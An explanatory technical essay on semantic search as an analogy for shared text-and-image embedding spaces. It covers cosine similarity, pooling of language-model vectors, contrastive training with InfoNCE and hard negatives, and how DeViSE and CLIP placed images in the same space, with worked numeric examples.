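# Semantic search with language models as an analogy for shared text and image embedding spaces

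## Semantic search and the analogy with images

Semantic search finds documents by meaning. A language model, which is a program that has learned the patterns of a large body of text, turns each document and the user's query into lists of numbers. The system then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, even if they share no words with it. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, describe semantic search as the default in most systems that fetch documents for a language model to read before it answers.

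CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, and its many successors are related models that turn both images and texts into lists of numbers of the same length, so that a program can compare a photograph with a sentence directly. People who already know semantic search usually hear these models explained as semantic search with pictures added. Programmers can build working software on that explanation, but its implications for how well such a model understands a picture are much less clear and depend on which parts of the analogy hold.

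### Search by words

Keyword search, the older method, looks for the query's own words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a keyword engine keeps an index of the documents in which each word occurs. The engine finds the documents that contain any of the query's words and ranks them by score. The common scoring formulas, tf-idf and BM25, raise a document's score when a query word occurs in it often, and raise it more when the word is rare in the collection. Across Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one and gets a rarity weight of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and gets 0. A document with none of the query's words scores 0 and does not appear in the results.

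With keyword search, the searcher has to guess which words the author used, and often guesses wrong. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), Furnas and colleagues put the probability that two people would choose the same name for the same computer command at between 0.07 and 0.18. Someone who wants to get rid of a file might type "remove", "delete", "erase" or "trash". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The passage with the answer names the actor Sala Baker, who played "the villain Sauron". The question and the passage both contain the title of the films, but so do many other passages, and a keyword engine can't pick out the right one by matching "bad guy" to "villain".

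### Texts as points

Semantic search replaces the word index with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model produces to represent an input. Two numbers locate a point on a map, three locate a point in a room, and the same arithmetic works with a thousand. The French company Mistral released Clipstral, a model for images, video and text, in November 2026. Its embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, according to its technical report, *Clipstral* (2026). Google's Gemini Embedding 2 produces 3,072 by default, according to Choi and Duerig's announcement, *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026).

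An embedding space is the set of positions that such vectors can take, with distance serving as a measure of relatedness. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, trace the idea to before language models, when Charles Osgood and colleagues in 1957 placed words on three scales: how pleasant the thing is, how strong an emotion it provokes and how much control it exerts. They gave "heartbreak" the scores (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), which define a point in a three-dimensional space. The individual numbers in a modern embedding have no such clear interpretation because the model learns them during training, but a user can still see which vectors lie near each other.

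The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the closeness of two vectors' directions. For vectors a and b with n numbers each, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. Without that division, long vectors would score high against almost everything. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, with other angles falling in between. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with vectors that count how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer". "Information" scores 0.996 against "digital" and 0.018 against "cherry". Many embedding models, including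 Clipstral, scale every vector they output to length 1, so the bottom line is 1 and cosine similarity equals the inner product.

### A search in three dimensions

Suppose a model produced embeddings of only three numbers, and gave the query "puppy care" the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The collection holds three documents. (The vectors are invented, to keep the sums short.)

| Document | Embedding | Products, added up | Score |
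|---|---|---|---|
| "feeding young dogs" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| "cat vaccination" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0 + 0 | 0.48 |
| "repairing bicycles" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |

Every vector here has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the inner product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The document on feeding dogs is the closest match, at an angle of about 16 degrees from the query, compared with 61 degrees for the cat document and 69 for the bicycle document. A keyword search would have returned nothing, because none of the three documents contains "puppy" or "care".

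The bicycle document still gets a score of 0.36 because semantic search scores every document. It would rank first if it were the only document in the collection. In a plain search the scores only rank the documents, so 0.36 does not mean that the document is 36 per cent relevant.

Nearest-neighbour search finds the vectors closest to a given one. A system embeds its documents once, in advance, and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the model embeds only the query, and the system compares the result with the stored vectors. Checking every document in a collection of a million, with vectors of 1,024 numbers, takes about a billion multiplications per query. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, with software such as Faiss. This method skips most of the collection but occasionally misses the closest item.

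Keyword search is still useful. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with embeddings at finding the files a programmer would have to edit, given a description of the change. Earlier comparisons had put embeddings well ahead. On tidily written descriptions, letting the keyword engine index whole files instead of fragments cut that lead from 0.121 to 0.034 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. Embeddings kept a larger share of their lead on rougher descriptions written by the programmers themselves. Each method did better on different queries, and nothing the researchers tried could predict which would do better on a given one. A fixed blend of the two rankings beat either alone. Sen and colleagues gave AI agents 116 questions about long conversations. When search results went straight into the agent's working text, keyword search produced more right answers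 than embeddings with every agent they tried, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the agent had to open a file to read the results, embeddings did better in five of ten cases. These agents write their own searches and can try another word when one fails, which a person typing a single query may not bother to do.

An uncaptioned photograph, by contrast, contains no words to index, so searching for one with a typed sentence requires some other way to match words to pictures.

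### Classification as search over labels

The same arithmetic can sort documents into categories. The highest-scoring document, "feeding young dogs", is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the model has also embedded two labels, "pets" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "vehicles" at (0, 0.6, 0.8). The document scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against "pets" and 0.48 against "vehicles", so the system assigns it to "pets". *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) describes this procedure for text, in which the system embeds the input and each candidate label, then picks the label with the highest cosine similarity.

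This is document search with the roles reversed. Search ranks documents by their similarity to one query, while classification ranks labels by their similarity to one document. Both use the same score, since the cosine of a and b equals the cosine of b and a. In this example, the label "pets" has the same vector as the query "puppy care", so its score is the 0.96 calculated above. This method is usually called zero-shot classification because the system needs no training examples for the labels. To add a category, a user types its name, and the model embeds it like any other text.

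*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the same steps for images. The names of all the categories in a dataset serve as candidate texts, and the system predicts the one that best fits the image. It embeds the names once and reuses the vectors for every image, much as a search engine stores its document vectors. It also adds a step, dividing the scores by a number called the temperature and then converting them into probabilities. With a temperature of 1, the scores 0.96 and 0.48 become 62 and 38 per cent; with a temperature of 0.1, they become 99 and 1 per cent. The order of the labels stays the same. The probabilities only compare the labels on offer, so a document about tax law would still be classified as pets or vehicles if those were the only two labels.

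### From documents to images

The analogy swaps the items one at a time and leaves the steps alone.

| Searching and sorting text | Searching and sorting images |
|---|---|
| a document | an image |
| a query | a caption that describes the wanted image |
| a label for a document | a label for an image |
| a model that embeds text | a model that embeds both images and text |
| cosine similarity of two text embeddings | cosine similarity of an image embedding and a text embedding |
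| the documents nearest to the query | the images nearest to the caption |
| the label nearest to the document | the label nearest to the image |

Hugging Face's *Multimodal Embedding & Reranker Models with Sentence Transformers*, a guide from a company that hosts models and the software to run them, tells programmers who have worked with text that they can compare a sentence with an image using "the same similarity functions". Its example uses a 2-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, two photographs and four captions. The model gave these scores:

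| Caption | Photo of a car | Photo of a bee |
|---|---|---|
| "A green car parked in front of a yellow building" | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| "A red car driving on a highway" | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| "A bee on a pink flower" | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| "A wasp on a wooden table" | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Each row of the table can be read as a search. For the caption about the bee, the bee photograph ranks first with a score of 0.67. The columns can be read as classifications, and the caption about the green car fits the car photograph best of the four. Each wrong caption differs only slightly from a right one, with a wasp instead of a bee or a red car instead of a green one, but the model still ranked the right captions well ahead.

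*Multi-Modal Spaces*, a 2026 post for students, also uses the analogy. It begins with a space where photographs of dogs cluster together, moves on to a second space where "canine" finds documents about dogs, and then merges the two so that typing "German Shepherd" finds the photographs. Mistral made a stronger claim when it released Clipstral on November 30, 2026, writing that search, classification and deduplication "all reduce to a fast nearest-neighbour lookup". This works for deduplication because two copies of a photograph have nearly the same embedding, so each is the other's nearest neighbour.

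### Three claims in one analogy

Someone who calls image search "semantic search with pictures" may be claiming that the two involve the same procedure, the same kind of embedding space, or the same kind of understanding. The rest of the text covers whether each claim is true, in that order.

Mistral's sentence is about the search procedure, which is to embed everything, compare the vectors by cosine similarity, and return the nearest. The tables above show how closely text and image search match once the vectors exist. The ways models learn to produce useful vectors from text and from pixels could differ a good deal without changing the lookup.

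If the space is of the same kind, the distance between a photograph and a sentence means the same thing as the distance between two sentences. *Multi-Modal Spaces* describes a photograph of a German Shepherd and the words "German Shepherd" as having the same or very similar coordinates. The technical report on Google's model, *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), describes a single space "where cross-modal semantic relationships are preserved", meaning relationships of meaning between different kinds of input. Image search can work even if image-text distances are not comparable to text-text distances. If a photograph of a puppy scored 0.40 against "puppy care" and every other photograph scored less, the search would return the right picture. But if the text documents from the worked example were added to the collection, "cat vaccination", at 0.48, would rank above the puppy. Scores that rank images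 correctly need not be on the same scale as scores between texts. The real scores from the Qwen model give some reason to wonder whether the scales match, since an accurate caption for the car photograph scored only 0.51.

Choi and Duerig make their strongest claim about understanding when they credit the quality of Google's embeddings to the underlying model's "multimodal understanding capabilities" and write that it "natively understands" inputs that mix pictures with text. The analogy can lead a reader to a similar view through two disputable steps. The first is that a model that puts "bad guy" next to "villain" has grasped something about what the words mean, and the second is that a model that puts a photograph next to its caption has therefore grasped something similar about the picture. The lookup supports neither step, since a spreadsheet could do the sums in the puppy example without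 any knowledge of dogs. Any understanding in such a system would lie in how the model turns words or pixels into vectors.

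## How a language model turns text into searchable vectors

A language model turns any text it processes into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It produces far too many vectors for a search system, and its training shapes them for predicting the next word rather than for search. To build a search engine on a language model, developers have to reduce the vectors to one per text, and then give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together.

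### From many vectors to one

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Feeding young dogs" might become three tokens, while a rare surname might become five. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Each of the model's layers then updates every token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors, a step called attention, and the vectors for the two uses of "bank" become different. LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A paragraph of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 vectors.

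Language models differ in which parts of a text attention can use. In BERT, which Google published in 2018, each token can draw on the text both before and after it. In GPT-3, LLaMA and most other models that write text, a token can draw only on what comes before it, because these models learn by predicting each next token and seeing the later text would reveal the answer. In such a model, the vector for "feeding" contains nothing about dogs, and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole phrase.

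Going from many vectors to one is called pooling. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens in one layer, usually the last layer or a late one. Last-token pooling keeps the final token's vector and drops the rest. Suppose a model gave the three tokens these vectors (invented, like the earlier ones):

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| feeding | (0.2, 1.4, 0) |
| young | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) |
| dogs | (1.2, 0.6, −0.6) |
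| mean of the three | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The search example used the mean of the token vectors as the embedding of "feeding young dogs", which scored 0.96 against "puppy care". Last-token pooling would use only the vector for "dogs", and the score would fall to 0.90. For models in which each token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, *SGPT* (Muennighoff, 2022) proposed a compromise between the two, a weighted average in which the second token counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

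The best choice depends on whether the developer trains the model further. Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering*, compared the options on 21 tests of grouping texts by topic, using a small Llama model that they had not trained further. Mean pooling scored 45.8 per cent, last-token pooling 33.2, and the vector of an added end-of-text marker 23.4. OpenAI and Alibaba have still built strong embedding models that use the end marker's vector, because they trained the models further so that this vector represents the text well.

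### What next-word training leaves behind

Researchers often judge sentence vectors against human ratings. In the standard tests, people scored pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 for closeness of meaning, and the researchers check whether the cosine similarities put the pairs in the same order. They report a rank correlation multiplied by 100, so 100 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseEOL*, give averages over seven such tests for LLaMA-2-7B, without any extra training:

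| How the vector is obtained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Last token | 31.88 |
| Mean of all tokens | 47.06 |
| Last token, after a prompt asking for one word (PromptEOL) | 74.88 |
| The same, averaged with a vector for the reversed text (ReverseEOL) | 78.69 |

The first score is low because the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token. After a finished sentence, that next token might well be "The", whatever the sentence was about. Sentences on unrelated subjects can therefore end in similar vectors, and paraphrases can end in rather different ones if their likely continuations differ.

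*Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes PromptEOL, which puts the text into the template `This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "` and uses the vector of the final token. The most likely next word is one that sums up the sentence, so the vector used to predict it has to capture the gist. The opening quotation mark at the end keeps the model from predicting punctuation instead of a word. For "A jockey riding a horse.", the word whose own vector best matched the result was "Equestrian" with this template and "The" when "in one word" was left out.

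The idea of limiting the model to one word came from an oddity in BERT, which learns by filling gaps in text. In an earlier method, BERT completed the template "This sentence means ___." and the vector at the gap represented the sentence. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the full stop after the gap, the score on one test fell from 73.44 to 33.89. They argue that the full stop leaves room for only one word, which must then stand for the whole sentence. A model that draws only on earlier text can't use a full stop after the gap, so the words before the gap have to set the limit.

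The model's weights are the same in the first and third rows of the table, yet the score rises by 43 points. The information about meaning must therefore already have been in the model, but cosine similarity on the plain last token did not capture it. A model that is larger or writes better does not necessarily give better vectors. Among Meta's OPT models, Jiang and colleagues got a score of 73.18 from the version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and 68.84 from the version with 66 billion. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, where a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than a 32-billion-parameter one.

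ReverseEOL works around the restriction that each word can draw only on earlier text. Lin and colleagues feed the model "The little dog is chasing a cat" and then "cat a chasing is dog little The", with a prompt that announces the reversal, and average the two vectors. In the reversed text, each word can draw on the words that followed it in the original. The reversed text alone gives worse vectors than the normal text, 71.30 against 74.88, but the average of the two beats both. Averaging two different prompts over the normal text brought much smaller gains, and in one case a loss. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to context that is unavailable in the normal order. This can be only part of the explanation, because random shuffling in place of reversal still gave 76.74, about half of the gain. The method also requires the model to process every text twice.

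### Training on pairs

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their prompting method does not match models trained specifically for embedding. Those models are usually trained contrastively, which raises the scores of matching pairs of texts and lowers those of mismatched ones. Developers supply the matching pairs, and training determines where each text goes in the space, so nobody has to choose a position for a text about dogs.

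The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is InfoNCE. An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Token*, write it out in its standard form. For one query and N documents, of which the first is the match, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)) ]

Each s is the cosine similarity between the query and one document, and τ is the temperature, which works as it does in zero-shot classification. The exponential makes all the terms positive and stretches the gaps between them. The denominator sums the terms for all N documents, including the match, so the fraction is the match's share of the total and works as a probability. Its negative logarithm is 0 when the match's share is 1, and grows without limit as the share shrinks towards 0. Training averages this loss over many queries and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

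Take a query that scores 0.8 against its match and 0.6 and 0.3 against two other documents.

| Document | Score | exp(score/0.1) | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the match | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| wrong document A | 0.6 | 403 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| wrong document B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| loss | | | 0.13 | 0.89 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13, and the model has little left to learn from this query. At a temperature of 1 the same three scores give a loss of 0.89.

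The temperature also affects how strongly training corrects each mistake. The pressure to lower a wrong document's score is proportional to that document's probability. At a temperature of 0.1, document A gets 20 times as much pressure as document B, compared with only 1.35 times at a temperature of 1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the wrong documents with the highest scores. It is also necessary because cosine similarity only ranges from −1 to 1. At a temperature of 1, even the best possible arrangement, with the match at 1 and 255 wrong documents at −1, would give the match a probability of only 3 per cent. Muennighoff multiplies the scores by 20, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.05.

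Wrong documents are easy to find because they can come from the other pairs in the same training batch. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's first embedding models, treats neighbouring passages on the internet as matching pairs. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues processed thousands of pairs at a time and scored every first passage against every second one, which gives a square grid with the matches on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else. With their smallest model they used 12,288 pairs at once, so each passage had 12,287 wrong partners. They found that contrastive training did not produce useful vectors on its own, so they had to start from GPT models that had already learned to predict text. The contrastive training then rearranged what those models had learned.

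### Hard negatives and instructions

The model learns little from most of those wrong partners because they are already far from the text they are paired with, as when a passage about puppies is paired with one about tax law. A hard negative is a wrong document that resembles the right one. If document B in the worked example scored 0.75 instead of 0.3, the probability of the correct match at a temperature of 0.1 would drop from 0.88 to 0.57, and the loss would rise from 0.13 to 0.55.

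Hard negatives often come from two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, in which people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For "A man is playing a flute", a matching sentence might be "Someone is making music" and a hard negative might be "The man is asleep". Jiang and colleagues added one hard negative per query to the denominator of the loss. With this training and their one-word prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 85.70 on the seven similarity tests.

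Hard negatives make the training stricter, but they do not define what counts as similar. Neelakantan and colleagues ask whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar. Both sentences are about love and have the same grammar, but they report different facts. Their models did better than earlier ones at search and classification but worse on the similarity tests, and they suspect that the tests use another definition. OpenAI first dealt with this by selling different models for different purposes. For search, OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* lists one model for queries and another for documents, since a question and the passage that answers it are different kinds of text.

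A newer approach is to state the purpose in the input. Qwen3 Embedding, Alibaba's family of embedding models, takes a task instruction, then the query, then an end marker whose vector becomes the embedding. The same sentence can then get one vector for finding duplicates and another for finding answers. The choice of instruction matters a lot even without extra training. When Roth and colleagues wrapped each text in a phrase saying that it belongs to the following cluster, last-token pooling in the small Llama model improved from 33.2 to 46.8 per cent. Asking the model which cluster it would assign the sentence to lowered the score to 30.8. The two wordings ask for the same thing, which suggests that the vector depends on more than the text's meaning. Adding contrastive training on paraphrases written by a language model raised the better wording's score to 53.9.

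### Before and after Sentence-BERT

The first widely used text vectors represented single words. GloVe, from 2014, gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, and a program can represent a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. The average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Even so, in *Sentence-BERT* (2019), Reimers and Gurevych found that averaged GloVe vectors scored 61.32 on seven similarity tests, while the average of BERT's far more elaborate vectors scored 54.81. The vector of the special marker that BERT places at the start of a text scored 29.19.

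BERT was good at comparing sentences if it processed both at once, as a single input, and gave a score for the pair. This is expensive when there are many sentences. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a program has to score 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or 49,995,000, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Their alternative was to embed each sentence once, which took about 5 seconds, and then compare the vectors, which took about a hundredth of a second. They made the vectors good enough by training BERT further on a million sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. This took less than 20 minutes and raised the score of the base model to 74.89. (LLaMA-2-7B, with more than 60 times as many parameters, gets 74.88 from a prompt alone.)

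Separate embedding is fast, but it can be less accurate because the model fixes each sentence's position without seeing the other. A model that takes in both sentences can compare them word by word. Reimers and Gurevych tested the difference on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When the models had seen all three topics in training, separate vectors did almost as well as pairwise scoring. When the test topic was new, their correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower than with pairwise scoring. Many search systems now use both methods. OpenAI's *Search reranking with cross-encoders* describes using embeddings to find likely candidates quickly, then a slower model that processes the query and each document together to put them in order.

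OpenAI's first search service, the Search endpoint, let programmers rank documents with GPT-3 without using embeddings. OpenAI's statements about it all describe scores based on likelihood. According to OpenAI's answer in *Semantic Search doubt*, a thread on its developer forum, the system combined the query and each document into one prompt and computed a score from the tokens' log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to them. According to OpenAI's guide, quoted in the thread, scores usually ranged from 0 to 300, and a score above 200 suggested that the document was related to the query.

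The exact scoring method is less certain. In the guide, the score comes from the probability of the query given the document, while the forum answer mentions the document's tokens. In one user's experiments, the ranking seemed to follow similarity rather than likely continuation. OpenAI replied that the prompt contained extra text to make the score reflect relatedness. None of these accounts involves a stored vector for each document or a distance between vectors. Muennighoff, who tested the endpoint in October 2021, also suspected that it processed the query and document together.

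Muennighoff uses Bayes' theorem to explain why likelihood can rank documents. The probability of a document given a query is P(query | document) × P(document) / P(query). P(query) is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If P(document) is also about the same for every document, the ranking depends only on P(query | document), which a language model can compute when the document is placed before the query. Muennighoff built such a system from a public model with 6 billion parameters and used it to reorder the top 100 results from the keyword formula BM25. The average ranking score over 18 search tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.428 to 0.462.

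Scoring by likelihood requires running the model once for each pair of document and query, so OpenAI ran a keyword search first for large collections. According to OpenAI's *Clarification on "max_rerank"*, a programmer with 1,000 documents could have keyword search choose five and GPT-3 score only those. Keyword search could therefore exclude a passage that used "villain" where the query used "bad guy" before GPT-3 processed it.

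In another forum thread, *Why doesn't search endpoint use vector similarity methods?*, a programmer asked for vectors because they would be faster and cheaper. OpenAI pointed to its new embeddings service, launched in January 2022, which ran on the models of Neelakantan and colleagues. On a test with 4 million passages, the largest model scored 22.7 against 18.4 for BM25, without having trained on search data. On a broader set of 11 search tests, BM25 beat the models that had not trained on search data. OpenAI shut the Search endpoint down on December 3, 2022, as it had announced in *Answers, Classification, Search Endpoint Deprecation*, and recommended embeddings instead. Twelve days later it replaced five of its specialised embedding models with one, priced 99.8 per cent below its previous best, according to OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022).

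### Text embedding models in 2026

The leading text embedding models of 2026 are language models that have gone through contrastive training. Lin and colleagues name Gemini Embedding, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM-Embedding as the strongest, and attribute their lead to very large collections of training pairs and careful engineering. Other language models now write much of this data. According to Roth and colleagues, Alibaba trained Qwen3 Embedding first on 150 million pairs written by a 32-billion-parameter model, then on the best 12 million of them. Google has since added support for images, sound and video with Gemini Embedding 2.

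These models are much better than plain language models at placing paraphrases together, but the wording of a text still affects where they place it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sets of three sentences. One set starts from "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". A paraphrase has "individuals" who are "positioned close to" the table, and a decoy repeats the original except that the boxes are closed. A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the decoy. A model that placed the three at random would pass a third of the time, and one that relied on shared words would nearly always fail.

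Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma models that had no embedding training, along with two models that did, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter KaLM model. The two embedding models were almost perfect on sentences about facts, where the decoy named another person or place. On 4,752 sets built from photograph captions, they did best when the decoy changed the main object and struggled when it changed only a property, such as from open to closed, or a relation, such as from inside to outside. Every model made such errors at every layer, though less often in the later layers.

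An and colleagues found similar evidence when they passed trained embeddings back through the language model's original output layer, which turns vectors into words. For a sentence about the noori, a stringed instrument with a goatskin cover and a drum-like sound, the top results from various models included "instrument", "string", "drum" and "musical". The first two occur in the sentence, at least as parts of words, and the others do not. Such an embedding is close to a list of a text's main words and their relatives. The list is useful for finding documents on the same subject, but it barely reflects details such as whether the pizza boxes are open or closed.

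The captions test is deliberately harsh. In an ordinary collection, few documents differ from the right one by a single word, so a search for "puppy care" will seldom turn up a document with similar wording but the wrong meaning. The weakness matters more in collections full of near-duplicates, such as product listings, contracts or captions, where a search for open pizza boxes can rank a caption about closed ones above an accurate description that is worded differently.

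## How images were placed in the same space

A photograph reaches a computer as a grid of coloured dots, or pixels, so a tokenizer has nothing to cut into words. By 2012, networks that had trained on labelled photographs could turn the pixels into a list of numbers and use it to choose among a fixed set of categories. Those numbers bore no relation to the ones that language models produced for words, so nobody could search photographs with a sentence by comparing the two. Researchers have since connected them by fitting images to a text space that already existed, by training an image encoder and a text encoder together, and by giving embedding training to language models that can already process pictures. (An encoder is a network that turns an input into its embedding.)

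### Images fitted to word vectors

Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *DeViSE*, began by training a small language model on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia to predict the words around each word. The model learned one fixed vector for each of about 155,000 words and phrases, and terms with similar uses had vectors close together. For example, the nine nearest neighbours of "tiger shark" were all sharks.

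The researchers processed the images with a network modelled on the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs assign photographs to 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer, which chose among the categories, with a linear projection. This grid of adjustable weights turned the network's 4,096 output numbers into a vector of 500 or 1,000 numbers, the same length as the word vectors. They then kept the word vectors fixed and trained the network to give a photograph of a tiger shark, for example, a vector close to the one for "tiger shark".

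The loss for one photograph was

loss = max(0, 0.1 − s₁ + s₂) + max(0, 0.1 − s₁ + s₃) + …

Here s₁ is the inner product of the image's vector with the correct label's vector, and the other scores belong to wrong labels. If the correct label scores 0.60, a wrong label at 0.55 adds 0.05 to the loss. A wrong label at 0.45 adds nothing, because it trails by more than 0.1. Frome and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that only pulled each image towards its own label, and got about half the accuracy. With that loss, an image can move closer to the right label and still be closer to a wrong one, in which case the lookup returns a wrong label.

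On the 1,000 categories used in training, DeViSE's first answer was right 54.9 per cent of the time, against 55.6 for the original network. A control version that gave every label a random vector still reached 50.5, so the word vectors contributed little to this accuracy. They mattered for labels that had no photographs in the training set. If the network has trained on tiger sharks and blue sharks, a picture of an oceanic whitetip shark should land near them. The word vector for "oceanic whitetip shark" is also in that area, while the one for "nuclear submarine" is far away.

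Frome and colleagues tested this on 1,589 new categories related to the old ones. The system's first answer was right 6.0 per cent of the time, about 95 times the rate of random guessing, and the right label was among its first 20 answers in 36.4 per cent of cases. With 20,841 new categories, those figures fell to 0.8 and 6.0 per cent. The system also favoured the labels it had trained on. Adding the 1,000 old labels to the 1,589 new ones as options cut the share of right first answers to 0.8 per cent.

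A label also records very little about a photograph. If photographs of a red car on a highway and a green car in a garage are both labelled "sports car", training pushes them towards the same target vector. A search for the red car would then depend on whatever differences training had not removed.

### Two encoders trained on captions

CLIP learned from captions, which contain more information than labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes how OpenAI gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The team listed 500,000 words and phrases, mostly from Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each, which kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. By comparison, the carefully annotated photograph collections of the time held about 100,000 images each.

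OpenAI first tried training a model to write the caption of each image. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that only predicted which words the caption contained, in any order. Many different captions suit any one photograph, so the exact wording is hard to predict and of little use. Training the simpler model to match captions to images, instead of predicting their words, made it another four times as efficient.

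CLIP is a dual encoder, which means it embeds the two items of a pair separately and compares them only through one score. In its best version, the image encoder is a Vision Transformer. It cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The text encoder is a 12-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2. It takes up to 76 tokens and uses the vector at the end-of-text marker as its output. Separate linear projections then map the outputs of the two encoders to vectors of the same size, which CLIP scales to length 1.

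CLIP's image and text encoders both started from random weights. When OpenAI trained its text embedding models a year later, contrastive training did not work without a GPT model as the starting point. The training pairs may explain some of the difference. Neighbouring passages from a web page often share words, so a model can match many of them by vocabulary alone, while a photograph and its caption have no such overlap.

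Training uses the contrastive loss and the square grid of scores from text embedding, with photographs in place of one set of texts. Here is a batch of three pairs, with invented cosine similarities:

| | "a puppy eating" | "a cat at the vet" | "a man mending a bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the puppy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| photo of the cat | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

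Each row is a choice among captions for one photograph, and each column is a choice among photographs for one caption. CLIP computes a loss for every row and column, with the diagonal entry as the match, and averages the losses. At a temperature of 0.1, the right caption gets a probability of 0.88 in the cat's row. The right photograph gets only 0.72 in the cat's column, because the puppy photograph scores 0.6 against the caption about the vet. Training on rows alone would penalize that mistake less. Using both directions also trains the model to search for pictures with a sentence and for sentences with a picture.

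OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each grid held more than a billion scores. CLIP learned its temperature during training, starting at 0.07. OpenAI stopped it from falling below 0.01, where the system multiplies every cosine by 100, because training became unstable without that limit. The largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

### Labels written as captions

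When CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with category names, the wording of the names matters. A single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" in a collection of pet photographs means a breed of dog, which isn't clear from the word alone. Captions on the internet are also rarely a single word, so "A photo of a boxer." looks more like the training data than "boxer" does. This template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and adding "a type of pet" helped with the pet photographs. OpenAI gained another 3.5 points on ImageNet by embedding each label in 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big" and "a photo of a small" something, and averaging the vectors. A program can store the average, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

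Suppose a photograph of a dog has these cosine similarities with three labels:

| Label | Cosine | Multiplied by 100 | Probability | Probability without multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | 0.27 | 27 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.24 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| "A photo of a bicycle." | 0.20 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.32 |

The dog label scores only 0.03 higher than the cat label. The answer is confident because CLIP multiplies the scores by a scale it learned in training, which raises the difference to 3. Since e³ is about 20, the dog's probability is about 20 times the cat's. The photograph is nearly at right angles to every label, including the correct one, with all the angles between 74 and 79 degrees. In the puppy example, which compared text with text, even the irrelevant document on bicycles scored higher, at 0.36.

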